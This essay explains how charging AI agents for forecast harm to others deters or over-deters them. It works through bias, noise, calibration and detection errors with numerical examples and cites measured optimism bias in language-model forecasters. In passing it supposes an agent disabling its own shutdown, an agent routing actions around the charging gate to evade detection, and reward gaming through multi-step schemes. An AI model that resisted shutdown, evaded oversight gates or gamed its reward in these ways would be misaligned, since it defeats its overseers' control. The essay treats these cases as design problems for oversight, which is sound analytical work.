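# How errors in harm forecasts under-deter or over-deter AI agents that are charged for predicted harm

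## Charging an AI agent for the harm its action is forecast to cause

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders, sending payments, editing databases or deploying code. Some of these actions harm people who had no part in the decision. One way to restrain the agent is to charge it for that harm before it acts. A separate system forecasts the harm to others and subtracts that amount from what the agent stands to gain. The agent goes ahead only if something is left over, and otherwise does something safer. The scheme can only be as good as the forecast, because the harm has not happened yet and nobody can measure it.

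The idea comes from economics. In 1920, the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed that a tax equal to the damage a polluter does to others would make the polluter treat that damage as a cost of production. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, applied the same reasoning to law enforcement. He treated crimes as a subset of the activities that impose costs on outsiders, and measured the net damage to society as the harm minus the offender's gain. In his account, a person offends when doing so brings more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. The theory transfers easily to software because it doesn't depend on conscience. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies it to an AI that needs zinc and gives human welfare zero weight. The AI still buys the zinc instead of stealing it if humans can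 impose a sanction that makes stealing worse for it than buying.

Most proposals to tax AI would tax companies or their customers rather than the AI agent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys such taxes on corporate income, AI services and particular AI activities. A charge on the agent applies to each action separately and is part of the calculation the agent uses to choose an action.

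### Why the charge comes before the harm

Courts usually deal with harm after it happens. The victim sues, a judge sets the damages, and the prospect of paying them deters other potential offenders. This deterrent works only on those who look far enough ahead to take the damages into account.

Many artificial agents give little or no weight to damages due far in the future. Reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by reward, typically has the agent maximise the sum of its rewards up to some horizon, often with a discount on later ones. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the horizon with a treasure at the end of a tunnel 100 steps long. An agent that sees only 50 steps ahead assigns zero value to entering the tunnel. If a lawsuit were at the end instead, the agent would likewise give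 no weight at step one to damages due at step 100. Discounting has nearly the same effect. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a $100 liability due in 50 steps counts for about 52 cents now.

How far ahead an agent plans can change which action it prefers. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent that plans over a shorter period than the person it works for. In its example, the agent picks a risky action when it plans 100 steps ahead but not when it plans 200 steps ahead. Limits on computation can force an agent to use a short horizon, but some designers choose one deliberately. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the agent considers only the reward of its next action, so that it has no incentive to game its reward through a multi-step scheme. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that plans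 only a fixed number of steps ahead, also for safety. Designers who limit an agent's horizon in these ways can't use later liability to deter it, because the agent doesn't consider consequences beyond its horizon.

The remaining option is to charge the agent when it acts. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) writes the utility of a fully myopic agent, one with a discount factor of zero, as the value it gets now minus the payment it makes now, so no later payment affects it. *MONA* also changes the immediate payoff, but through a reward instead of a charge. An overseer with more foresight than the agent judges where an action will lead, and that judgement becomes part of the agent's immediate reward.

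The case is weaker for a patient agent. Thompson lists myopia as one of three conditions that must all hold for the worst outcome, along with humans having no credible sanctions and no exit. An agent that cares about its long-run position could respond to later liability much as a firm does. Waiting is still risky, though, because agents act quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent repeats the error in every order that depends on the page until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. In the book's example, the agent placed forty bad orders before anyone looked.

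Charging early has its own difficulty because many harms take time to develop. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve later, compared with doing nothing. The simplest version of the penalty compares the two only one step ahead. Suppose the agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables the shutdown. One step ahead, disabling looks almost harmless, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the shutdown on the next step. The penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown gives 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 100 at γ = 0.99. To fix this, the paper bases the penalty on a forecast, running a model forward from both the action and doing nothing, then comparing where they end.

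### Gain, expected harm, safe default and charge

The *gain*, written *g*, is the value of an action measured by the agent's own objective. If a purchasing agent's objective is to save its owner money, and switching to a new supplier would save $120, then *g* is $120.

The *expected harm*, *h*, is the true average harm to other people, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For example, an act with a fifty percent chance of causing $500 of harm has an expected harm of $250 (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993, *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*). For AI agents, the calculation can include more factors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* multiplies the probability of failure by the exposure, the agent's authority and how far an error propagates, then adds up the results for every party the action reaches.

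Harm is measured against a *safe default*, the least harmful alternative open to the agent, which is often doing nothing. *h* counts only the harm beyond what the default would cause. If an action would leave others $300 worse off on average and the default would leave them $200 worse off, *h* is $100. This makes *h* a counterfactual measure in the sense of *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), in which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that prices each tool call, and gives practical defaults. The agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, or prepares a payment for someone to approve instead of paying an invoice. In Chen's system, the contract fixes the default beforehand. An operator who could choose it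 after seeing the price would pick whichever default made the price lowest.

The last quantity is the *charge*, *c*, which the system subtracts from the agent's gain if the agent acts. Ideally *c* would equal *h*, but in practice it is an estimate of *h*.

### Two decision rules

An agent that acts nets *g* − *c*, and one that takes the safe default nets zero, because gain and harm are both measured relative to that default. So the agent acts when *g* > *c*. This assumes that the agent gives a dollar of charge the same weight as a dollar of gain. Whether language-model agents do so is an open empirical question.

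When the agent acts, its side gains *g* and everyone else loses *h*. The charge doesn't change society's total, because it only moves money from one party to another. The social rule is therefore to act when *g* > *h*. Polinsky and Shavell use "first-best" for the outcome in which people act if and only if their gain exceeds the harm.

The two rules coincide when *c* equals *h*. The system that sets the charge does not need information about the agent's gain, which is the main advantage of a charge over a list of permitted actions. The forecaster estimates the harm, and the agent compares the resulting charge with its own gain.

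The assumption that the agent's gain benefits somebody is open to question. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, count offenders' gains as part of social welfare, and they note that the main effect of excluding them would be that more acts count as undesirable. An AI agent can have an objective that nobody values, such as a score in a badly specified task, and then its gain *g* overstates the benefit. Gain and benefit are treated as equal below unless stated otherwise.

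The other assumption is that the agent always pays. When an authority catches only some offenders, the fine has to be larger than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell's formula, which Bentham had essentially stated in 1789, divides the harm by the probability of detection. For a harm of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection, the right fine is $4,000. If every action has to pass through a gate that levies the charge, detection is certain and the right charge equals the harm. When an agent can go around the gate, detection is no longer certain and the charge again has to exceed the harm. Ng and colleagues concede that their pricing scheme cannot bind agents outside platforms built to enforce it.

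### A thousand opportunities

Suppose an agent has 1,000 opportunities to act, each with an expected harm of $100. The gains from acting are spread evenly from $0 to $200, so about five opportunities fall within each dollar of gain.

| Charge per action | Actions taken | Total gain | Total harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| $100 | 500 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
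| $200 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With no charge, the agent takes every opportunity, and the total harm equals the total gain. At $100, it takes only the 500 opportunities with gains above $100. These gain $150 and do $100 of harm on average, so together they add $25,000. No other charge gives a higher total. A charge of $101 would make the agent drop about five actions that gain slightly more than the harm they do, and a charge of $99 would make it add about five that gain slightly less.

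The bottom row shows why deterrence alone is a poor target. The *deterrence condition* holds when the agent's expected charge exceeds its expected gain, so the agent refrains. A $200 charge meets this condition for all 1,000 opportunities. It prevents $100,000 of harm but leaves society exactly as well off as with no charge, because it also deters the 500 actions worth taking. This charge would look perfect if we counted only prevented harm. Becker made the same point about crime when he asked how many offences a society should permit, a question that makes sense only if the best number can be above zero.

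A designer might try to meet the condition with a smaller charge, equal to the agent's own gain. If every agent is charged this way, all of them are deterred, including those whose gain exceeds the harm. Polinsky and Shavell's 1993 paper identifies a second weakness, which arises when the authority misestimates the gain. If the true gain is $1,000 and the authority estimates $950, the agent nets $50 by acting, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. Deterrence is much less sensitive to error when the charge is based on harm, because the charge for a very harmful act stays high even if the estimate is somewhat off.

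They illustrate this with a population of one million whose gains and harms each vary evenly and independently from $1 to $100. People know the authority's errors in advance and pay only when it judges the harm to exceed the gain. With errors of at most $1 in either estimate, welfare falls 32% short of the ideal when the payment equals the estimated gain, and less than 1% short when it equals the estimated harm. If the error in harm can be as large as $25, the shortfall under the harm-based payment is only 4%. These percentages are specific to the example, but the reason for them applies generally.

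In an example from Ng and colleagues, the actor pays for each unit of harm and chooses how much to do. Two oil refineries, one twice as clean as the other, can each produce 100 million litres of fuel a day, and both do so when emissions have no price. At $190 per ton of greenhouse gas, the cleaner one produces about 63 million litres and the dirtier one about 51 million. Emissions fall by roughly nine tenths, while the refineries still make more than half of the fuel.

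### A formal proposal for learning agents

The refineries face a price calculated in advance, but Ng and colleagues also propose recalculating the charge at every step for a group of learning agents that interfere with one another. Their method adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a pricing rule from auction theory. At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible combination of actions, and the mechanism selects the combination with the highest total value. Each agent pays the difference between the highest total value the other agents could have had and the total they get under the selected combination.

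Suppose only one of two agents fits in the tunnel, and the first values the treasure at 100 and the second at 90. The mechanism sends in the first agent and charges it 90, which is what the second agent loses, so the first agent nets 10. If each agent knows the environment fully and the others report honestly, an agent does best by reporting honestly too.

Each value in these reports is an agent's forecast of its reward up to its own horizon, less the payments it expects to make. If the second agent sees only 50 steps ahead, it reports a value of zero for entering, and the first agent pays nothing for a loss of 90. Ng and colleagues do not work through this case, but it follows from their payment rule, so a short horizon on the victim's side can also distort the charge. They acknowledge that the good properties of their definition depend on extreme assumptions about what the agents know.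 Their practical versions replace that knowledge with models learned from data, which make errors.

### The kinds of forecast error

An error in the charge can cause under-deterrence or over-deterrence. *Under-deterrence* occurs when the agent takes an action whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. If the harm is $100 and the charge is $80, an agent that would gain $90 goes ahead, and society loses $10. *Over-deterrence* occurs when the agent gives up an action whose benefit exceeds its expected harm, as when a charge of $130 stops an action with a gain of $120 and a harm of $100. *Chilling* is over-deterrence, especially of actions with uncertain outcomes.

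*Bias* is forecast error that does not average to zero. A forecaster who predicts $80 of harm for every action in the running example has a bias of minus $20. *Noise* is error that varies from action to action but averages to zero. If half the forecasts are $70 and half are $130, the average is right but every charge is off by $30.

*Calibration* is agreement between forecasts and average outcomes. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. *Tail miscalibration* is miscalibration about the probability or size of rare, severe harms. Suppose the $100 of expected harm comes entirely from a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 100,000 will charge $10, and several hundred actions without a loss will provide almost no evidence of the mistake.

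The effect of an error also depends on when the agent learns the charge. A *posted charge* is one the agent sees before it decides. If the posted charge is $130 and the true harm is $100, an agent that would gain $120 refrains, even though its gain would exceed the harm. An *after-the-fact charge* is set once the harm is known, so the agent has to predict it when deciding. If the same agent thinks charges of $70 and $130 are equally likely, it expects to pay $100 and goes ahead, provided that it is indifferent to risk and looks far enough ahead to consider the payment.

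An agent charged after the fact decides using its own forecast of the harm. If it expects to pay $40 when the average bill is $100, it will take any action with a gain above $40, however accurately a court later measures the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies the corresponding problem for AI developers who are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society and whose beliefs the regulator cannot observe. Taxing these developers on the damage that actually occurs fails to align their incentives, both when they test a system and when they release it. Taxing them beforehand on expected damage can work at release, though it may encourage too much experimentation during testing.

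## Forecasts that are wrong in one direction

A forecaster with a bias of *b* sets a charge of *h* + *b* for every action. The agent acts when its gain exceeds the charge, so its cut-off moves from *h* to *h* + *b*. Only decisions with gains between those two amounts change.

In the running example, each action does $100 of harm, and about five possible actions have gains within any one-dollar range. If the charge is $80, agents also take the 100 actions with gains between $80 and $100. These gain $90 on average, so society loses an average of $10 on each, or $1,000 in all. If the charge is $120, agents forgo the 100 actions with gains between $100 and $120. These would have produced an average net benefit of $10 each, so society again loses $1,000. Either error reduces the total net benefit from $25,000 to $24,000.

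The general formula follows from the same steps. Let *f*(*h*) be the density of gains at *h*, meaning the share of opportunities that fall within each dollar of gain near that point. A bias of *b*, in either direction, changes the decision on a share *f*(*h*) × |*b*| of the opportunities. The loss on each of them runs from zero at the correct cut-off to |*b*| at the wrong one, so it averages half of |*b*|. Multiplying the two gives:

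loss per opportunity ≈ ½ × *f*(*h*) × *b*²

In the example, the density is 1/200 per dollar, so a $20 bias costs ½ × 1/200 × 20², or $1 per opportunity. The formula is exact here because the density of gains is constant. When the density varies, the formula is approximate and works best for small biases.

Because the loss grows with the square of the bias, a $5 bias costs $62.50 over the 1,000 opportunities, while a $50 bias costs $6,250. The loss also depends on how many gains lie close to the true harm. If all 1,000 gains lay between $90 and $110, a $10 bias would cost $2,500, ten times what it costs in the example. If half the gains were $20 and the other half $180, the same bias would cost nothing because it would change no decision.

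In *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary entry on the economics of enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) argue that the best expected fine is somewhat below the harm when catching offenders costs money. The lower fine leads more people to offend, but their gains nearly equal the harm they do, so society loses almost nothing from these extra offenses and saves on enforcement. By the same reasoning, a cheaper forecaster that sets every charge $5 too low is worth using if it saves more than $62.50 per 1,000 opportunities.

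### Where the symmetry ends

Wrongly stopping an action costs *g* − *h*, which can't be more than the forgone gain, while wrongly allowing one costs *h* − *g*, which can be almost the entire harm. In the running example, neither loss can exceed $100 per action, but only because the highest gain is twice the harm.

Suppose the true harm is $300 and the gains still run from $0 to $200, so no action is worth taking. A forecast of $600, twice the true harm, causes no loss because the agent should refrain anyway. If the forecast is $150, half the true harm, the agent takes 250 actions that gain $175 on average and do $300 of harm each. The net loss is $31,250, more than any overcharge could cause in the original example.

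The comparison reverses when the harm is low. If the true harm is $20, an agent that pays nothing takes 100 actions that do more harm than good, at a total loss of $1,000. A charge of $200 stops 900 beneficial actions and costs $81,000. So it isn't always safer to charge too much. But over-deterrence can never cost more than the total gains available, $100,000 here, which a designer may be able to estimate fairly well. Losses from under-deterrence have no such limit when the harm is large, and a forecast of a rare disaster can easily be ten times too low.

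### False charges on the safe default

The agent responds to the difference between the charge for acting and the charge for the alternative. The charge for the safe default should be zero. Suppose a purchasing agent's safe default is to save an order as a draft, but the forecaster mistakes the draft for a live order and charges $40. The charge for placing the order is correct at $100, but it is now only $60 more than the charge for saving the draft. The agent's cut-off therefore falls from $100 to $60. It places 200 harmful orders with gains between $60 and $100, and society loses $4,000.

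If the forecaster overcharged the order by $40 as well, the agent would face $140 against $40 and would decide correctly, because a constant error cancels when it applies to both options. A proportional error changes the difference between them. If an action would leave others $300 worse off and the default would leave them $200 worse off, the right charge is $100. A forecaster who overstates both harms by 20% would predict $360 and $240, making the charge $120.

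Png made the point about courts in 1986, and Polinsky and Shavell's entry sets it out. Let *p* be the probability that the authority detects and examines a person, *a* the probability that it then wrongly clears someone who did the act, and *w* the probability that it wrongly charges someone who didn't. A person who acts expects to pay *p*(1 − *a*)*c*, and one who refrains expects to pay *pwc*. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if:

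*g* > *p*(1 − *a* − *w*)*c*

If the authority examines everyone, wrongly clears 10% of the guilty and wrongly charges 20% of the innocent, a $100 charge deters only as much as a $70 charge applied without error, because guilt raises the expected charge from $20 to $90. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the standard theory as treating the conviction of an innocent person and the acquittal of a guilty one as equivalent, because both weaken deterrence equally.

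Raising the charge to about $143 would restore the $100 difference. The agent would then expect to pay $129 for acting and $29 for refraining. Its choices would be right, but its owner would pay an average of $29 each time it refrained, and an owner who earned less than that per task would switch it off. Polinsky and Shavell likewise argue that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in a desirable activity at all. A higher charge can't fix this, so it may be worth spending money to reduce errors. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) analyses the value of reducing such errors and how the errors affect the best probability and size of a sanction.

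Not every false charge weakens deterrence in this way. *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) distinguishes mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. A person risks being convicted of somebody else's crime whether or not they commit one themselves. Similarly, if two agents share an account and one regularly pays $40 for the other's orders, it pays that $40 whatever it does, so its own $100 charge still deters it fully. However, the agent that placed the orders escapes the $40 charge.

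### Charges the agent escapes

An agent might avoid a charge because it acts outside the gate that levies the charge or because the system fails to register the action. If one action in five goes uncharged, an agent facing a correct $100 charge expects to pay $80 on average and behaves as if the forecast were $20 too low.

The usual remedy is to divide the charge by the probability of being charged, which raises it to $125. If levying a charge costs society something, Polinsky and Shavell add that cost. With an $8 human review for each charge, the charge would be $133.

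The remedy depends on another forecast, the probability that the system catches an action. A designer who believes that the system catches 80% of actions when it catches only 50% will set a charge of $125, and the agent will expect to pay $62.50. A single multiplier also works badly when the probability differs between kinds of action. Suppose the system catches every payment but only half of the data transfers, and the 1,000 opportunities divide equally between them. Without a multiplier, the expected charge is $100 for a payment and $50 for a data transfer, and the loss is $3,125. The average probability is 75%, so a designer might multiply every charge by 4/3. The expected charges then become $133 and $67. They average the correct $100, but the charge for every action is still wrong, and the loss falls only to about $2,780.

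The multiplier can also change the probability it is based on. Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, study private lawsuits, where some injurers escape because suing costs the victim too much. If one victim in ten sues, the simple formula gives a multiplier of ten. But if tenfold damages lead every victim to sue, injurers pay ten times the harm. Their preliminary estimate, using data from two studies of American litigation, is that a multiplier of about two deters correctly for the tort system as a whole.

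They also show that correct deterrence may cost society more than it saves. In one of their examples, an injurer can spend $20 to cut the probability of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, and a lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims sue, the injurer takes care and the expected total cost is $75.50. If they can't sue, he doesn't take care and the expected total is $75, which is 50 cents less.

Raising the charge could lower an AI agent's probability of being caught, because it gives the agent more reason to avoid the gate. Suppose the gate catches a quarter of actions and the designer raises the charge from $100 to $400. If the agent then finds a route on which the gate catches only a tenth, its expected charge is $40. That is more than the original $25 but far less than the $100 it would face if the gate still caught a quarter. Closing the route would then deter the agent more than raising the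 charge again.

### Charging the gain instead of the harm

A designer could avoid forecasting harm by charging the agent its own gain, which may be much easier to estimate. But if the estimate is too low, the agent keeps the difference, as in the example of the $1,000 gain. It then profits from acting however large the harm is, because the charge doesn't depend on the harm.

In the simulated population of a million from Polinsky and Shavell's 1993 paper, welfare is $16.665 million in the ideal case. Errors reduce it as follows.

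| Largest error in gain | Largest error in harm | Welfare, charge equal to harm | Welfare, charge equal to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $16.658 million (down less than 1%) | $11.270 million (down 32%) |
| $1 | $25 | $15.948 million (down 4%) | $10.795 million (down 35%) |

The 32% arises because errors come in whole dollars, so with a limit of $1, about one in three estimates of gain is $1 too low. About a third of the people whose harm exceeds their gain therefore go ahead, including some who gain $2 and do $100 of harm. When the charge equals the estimated harm, a person goes ahead wrongly only if the harm exceeds the gain by $2 or less. A $2 gap can go unpunished because the authority may overestimate the gain by $1 and underestimate the harm by $1, and so see nothing wrong with the act.

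More precise estimates of the gain don't solve the problem. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the loss from gain-based charges stays above some fixed amount however small the errors become, as long as underestimates remain about as likely as before. Suppose the system in the running example charges every action its estimated gain, and half of the estimates are a cent too low and half a cent too high. The agent takes the roughly 500 actions whose gain was underestimated. These actions gain $100 on average and each does $100 of harm, so the whole $25,000 benefit disappears. One-cent errors in a harm-based charge would reduce the benefit by less than a tenth of a cent in total.

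Polinsky and Shavell suggest charging the estimated gain plus a margin large enough to cover most underestimates. This suits a rule under which people pay only for acts the authority has judged undesirable, and it could be cheaper to run because the payments are smaller. But the authority must already compare gain with harm to make that judgement. Without that judgement, charging the gain plus a margin would deter nearly every action, good or bad.

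### Disagreement about the risk

An agent or its developer also has a forecast, which may be more optimistic than the system's. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer who sells licences for an AI system that may harm every household, and who suffers from that harm like any other member of society.

Suppose there are 100 households, and society expects each licence to cost every household, and the developer, $1, for a total harm of $101. The developer expects only 40 cents each. If the regulator waits and taxes the actual damage to the households, the developer expects to pay $40 in tax and bear 40 cents of harm itself, so it weighs $40.40 against its revenue. If the regulator instead charges its own forecast of $100 beforehand, the developer weighs $100.40. This is 60 cents below the full harm because the developer is still optimistic about its own share, and the regulator can close that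 gap by adjusting the tax. Charging beforehand therefore removes nearly all of the disagreement's effect on the decision to release.

It works less well at the testing stage, when the developer can release the system to a sample of users to learn about the risk. An optimistic developer expects the test to show that the system is worth selling, so it values the information more than society does and tests on too many people. The tax that would correct this depends on what the developer believes, which the regulator can't observe. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because pessimists would pay a lower tax and every developer would claim to be one. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the size of the test itself and then approve or withdraw the system based on the results.

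That conclusion assumes that society's expectation is correct. If the regulator is the one who overestimates harm, an approval rule bans the action however large its gain, whereas a charge that is too high still allows the actions with the largest gains. The argument for approval is therefore strongest where the regulator has good reason to trust its own forecast over the developer's.

### Directional bias in language models

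A language model is an obvious choice of forecaster, and three papers from 2026 measure whether such models err in one direction. None tests forecasts of harm from an agent's actions, but they give some idea of how large the bias could be.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models' forecasts with real outcomes on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three gave "Yes" too high a probability on average: GPT-4o by 11.8 percentage points, Claude Sonnet by 7.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.0. Averaging their forecasts would still leave a bias of 11 points. It would also do little to reduce their other errors, because the models tend to be wrong on the same questions (the average correlation between their errors was 0.77).

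In the running example, an error of that size would deter the agent from taking any of the 1,000 opportunities. Suppose the $100 of expected harm is a 10% chance of losing $1,000. A forecaster who asks whether the loss will happen, and gets an answer 11 points too high, will charge $210, which is more than the highest gain. This assumes that the average bias also applies to events with a 10% chance, which Spiro's averages don't establish.

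A model's bias can change direction from one set of questions to another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) scores yes-or-no answers about scientific developments on an index that is negative when a model leans towards "No". GPT-4o overrated "Yes" on the Metaculus questions but scores −0.6 on this index, while GPT-5.4 scores +0.2. After correction for these leanings, both models' accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A designer therefore can't measure a model's bias on general questions and subtract it from forecasts of harm.

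The wording of the question can also affect the forecast. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure in each of 60 short scenarios. The two should add up to 100%. Their score is the sum minus 100, and they call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

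The score doesn't fully support the labels. A model that gives success 60% and failure 50% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 50% and failure 60%. A positive score means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model underrates failure. A model could also be far too optimistic and score zero, if its two probabilities added up to 100%.

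The score measures how much a charge would depend on how the question is phrased. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. For a possible loss of $1,000, a system using it would charge $100 more, on average, by asking for the probability of harm than by asking for the probability of no harm and subtracting the answer from 100%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking directly for the probability of harm would lower the average charge by $77.

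Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. The training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by as much as 40.9 points. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias reduced its score by only about a third. The discrepancy disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, because the models repeated that figure. Where records show how often an action has caused harm, giving the forecaster that frequency will probably help more than telling it to be careful.

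## Random error in the charge and in the limit

Forecasts can be right on average but wrong about almost every action. Whether these errors cause damage depends on when the agent learns the charge.

Suppose the system in the running example assesses the $100 harm at $80 for a random half of the opportunities and at $120 for the rest. If the agent pays after acting and can't tell beforehand which figure will apply, it expects to pay $100, so it still takes the right 500 actions and society gets the full $25,000. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show that this holds for any error that averages to zero, as long as people pay every time they act, don't mind risk and can't predict the error.

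If the system posts the charges, the errors change which opportunities the agent takes. Among the 500 opportunities with an $80 charge, the agent wrongly takes 50 that would gain it between $80 and $100. Among the 500 with a $120 charge, it wrongly passes up 50 that would gain it between $100 and $120. The total loss is $1,000, the same as for a $20 bias, but half comes from under-deterrence and half from over-deterrence.

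A designer who tracked only the number of actions and the harm they did would miss this loss. The agent still takes 500 actions that do $50,000 of harm in total, as it would with correct charges. But 50 of them are the wrong ones, so the total gain falls from $75,000 to $74,000.

An after-the-fact charge can do the same damage if the agent can predict the error. Suppose two reviewers assess the harm after each action, one always $20 too high and the other always $20 too low. An agent that knows who is on duty will act more freely on the lenient reviewer's days, and the $1,000 loss returns. An agent could also learn the pattern from its past bills, so noise that does no damage at first may do some later.

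Posting the charge therefore has a cost, because it passes every forecast error on to the agent's decision.

### Bias and noise together

Call the error in the charge for a particular action *e*, so that the agent pays *h* + *e*. The formula for a constant bias applies to each action separately, with *e* in place of *b*, so the average loss depends on the average of *e*². That average equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, σ², which is their average squared distance from their own mean. The combined loss is:

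loss per opportunity ≈ ½ × *f*(*h*) × (*b*² + σ²)

Suppose the forecasts are $20 too low on average and also vary by $30 either way, so that half the charges are $50 and half are $110. The squared bias is 400 and the variance is 900. With a density of 1/200, the loss is 1,300/400, or $3.25 per opportunity and $3,250 over the 1,000 opportunities.

The formula helps a designer decide what to fix first. A forecaster whose errors have a $10 bias and a standard deviation (σ) of $40 causes a loss of $4,250 per 1,000 opportunities. Removing the bias would save $250, while halving the standard deviation would save $3,000. Under the formula, a safety margin doesn't compensate for noise. If the errors are $20 either way and the designer adds $20 to every charge, the loss doubles from $1,000 to $2,000. A margin can still make sense when losses from under-deterrence are much larger than losses from over-deterrence,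 but then the density of gains isn't constant over the range of the errors, and the formula is only a rough guide.

It also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the gains and that the agent considers each action on its own. An agent that compares many options will tend to pick one whose charge is too low, which increases the loss from noise.

### When accuracy is worth paying for

Now suppose half of the 1,000 actions do $50 of harm and half do $150, with gains spread evenly from $0 to $200 in both groups. The average harm is still $100. An authority that charges after the fact could bill everyone $100, or it could investigate each case and bill the actual harm. Kaplow and Shavell argue in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996) that the investigation has no social value to the extent that people, when deciding what to do, don't know the harm they might cause. Kaplow explains why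 in *Information and the aim of adjudication* by comparing people with different amounts of information.

If the agent can't tell the two kinds of action apart, it expects to pay $100 under either policy, so it makes the same choices and the money spent on investigation is wasted. Kaplow thinks this is often realistic. A careless driver may have a rough idea of the average injury but can't know who will be hurt or what that person earns.

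If the agent can tell the less harmful actions from the more harmful ones at no cost, accurate charges change its behaviour. Under a flat $100 charge, it passes up 125 of the less harmful actions, with gains between $50 and $100, and takes 125 of the more harmful ones, with gains between $100 and $150. Each mistake costs $25 on average. Charging for the actual harm prevents all 250 and raises the net benefit from $25,000 to $31,250. The investigations are worthwhile if they cost less than the $6,250 difference.

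The agent might also be able to find out the harm by paying for an inquiry before it acts. If the bills are accurate, the inquiry will show whether the charge would be $150 or $50. Suppose the inquiry costs $10. An agent that would gain $180 from acting won't buy one because it will act either way, and an agent that would gain $20 won't buy one because it won't act either way. Agents with gains between $70 and $130 will. There are 300 such opportunities, and society ends up $2,250 better off after subtracting the cost of the inquiries, but not the cost of making the bills accurate. If an inquiry cost more than $25, no agent would buy one, and accurate bills would again be worthless.

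A posted charge changes this argument because the agent can learn about the harm from the charge. If the system posts $50 for one kind of action and $150 for the other, an agent that knows nothing about harm will make all the right choices, because only the forecaster needs to know the harm. Kaplow and Shavell's result therefore leaves room for accuracy to be useful when an AI agent is ignorant of the harm it could do, provided that the agent gets the information before it decides.

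The forecaster doesn't know the agent's gain, so it can't tell when more precision would matter. At $10 each, precise forecasts for all 1,000 actions would cost $10,000 and add only $6,250 in value. The system could instead charge $100 for every action by default and offer a precise, binding charge for a $10 fee. Agents with gains between $70 and $130 would pay the fee, as before. But this works only if agents don't already know whether they are planning a $50 or a $150 action. If they knew, those planning a $50 action would request the precise charge, and those planning a $150 action would pay the default $100.

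An agent's owner may also value accuracy more than society does. Kaplow and Shavell observe that litigants generally gain from spending money to prove the size of the damages, and often spend too much. Suppose an action earns the owner $180 and does $100 of harm, but the system charges $120. The owner would spend up to $20 on an appeal to correct the charge. The agent will take the action whether or not the appeal succeeds, so the spending doesn't benefit society.

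### Calibrated forecasts that leave something out

Calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose each action in the previous example risks a $1,000 loss, with a 5% chance for half of the actions and 15% for the rest. A forecaster who gives every action a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the actions lead to a loss. But the resulting $100 charge is $50 too high for half of the actions and $50 too low for the others. These errors cost $6,250 compared with precise charges, as much as a $50 bias.

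The loss can be larger if more harmful actions tend to be more profitable. Suppose the gains run from $0 to $100 for the actions that do $50 of harm and from $100 to $200 for those that do $150. With a $100 charge, the agent takes none of the less harmful actions and all 500 of the more harmful ones. These gain $150 on average and do $150 of harm, so the net benefit is zero, the same as with no charge. Precise charges would produce a net benefit of $12,500. Even a flat charge of $50 or $150 would produce $6,250, although neither matches the average harm.

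Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) show how to measure this kind of loss in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*. They study taxes on products that harm outsiders to different degrees, when the tax can depend on only some of the features that determine the harm. Under certain conditions, the loss is half the responsiveness of demand multiplied by the sum of the squared errors in the tax. The bias-plus-variance formula has the same form, with the density of gains in place of the responsiveness of demand.

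The best available tax is then given by an ordinary regression, which fits the line that predicts harm with the smallest squared errors. Its R² is the share of the variation in harm that the prediction accounts for. Jacobsen and colleagues show that R² also equals the share of the possible improvement over a flat tax that the imperfect tax achieves. If R² is 0.4, the tax achieves 40% of the improvement that perfectly differentiated taxes would.

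In the example with harms of $50 and $150 and the same spread of gains in both groups, suppose a forecaster labels each action "low" or "high" and is right 80% of the time. Actions labeled low do $70 of harm on average and those labeled high do $130, so a calibrated system charges those amounts. The R² is only 0.36, and the labels add $2,250 of the possible $6,250. With 90% accuracy, they would add 64% of the possible amount.

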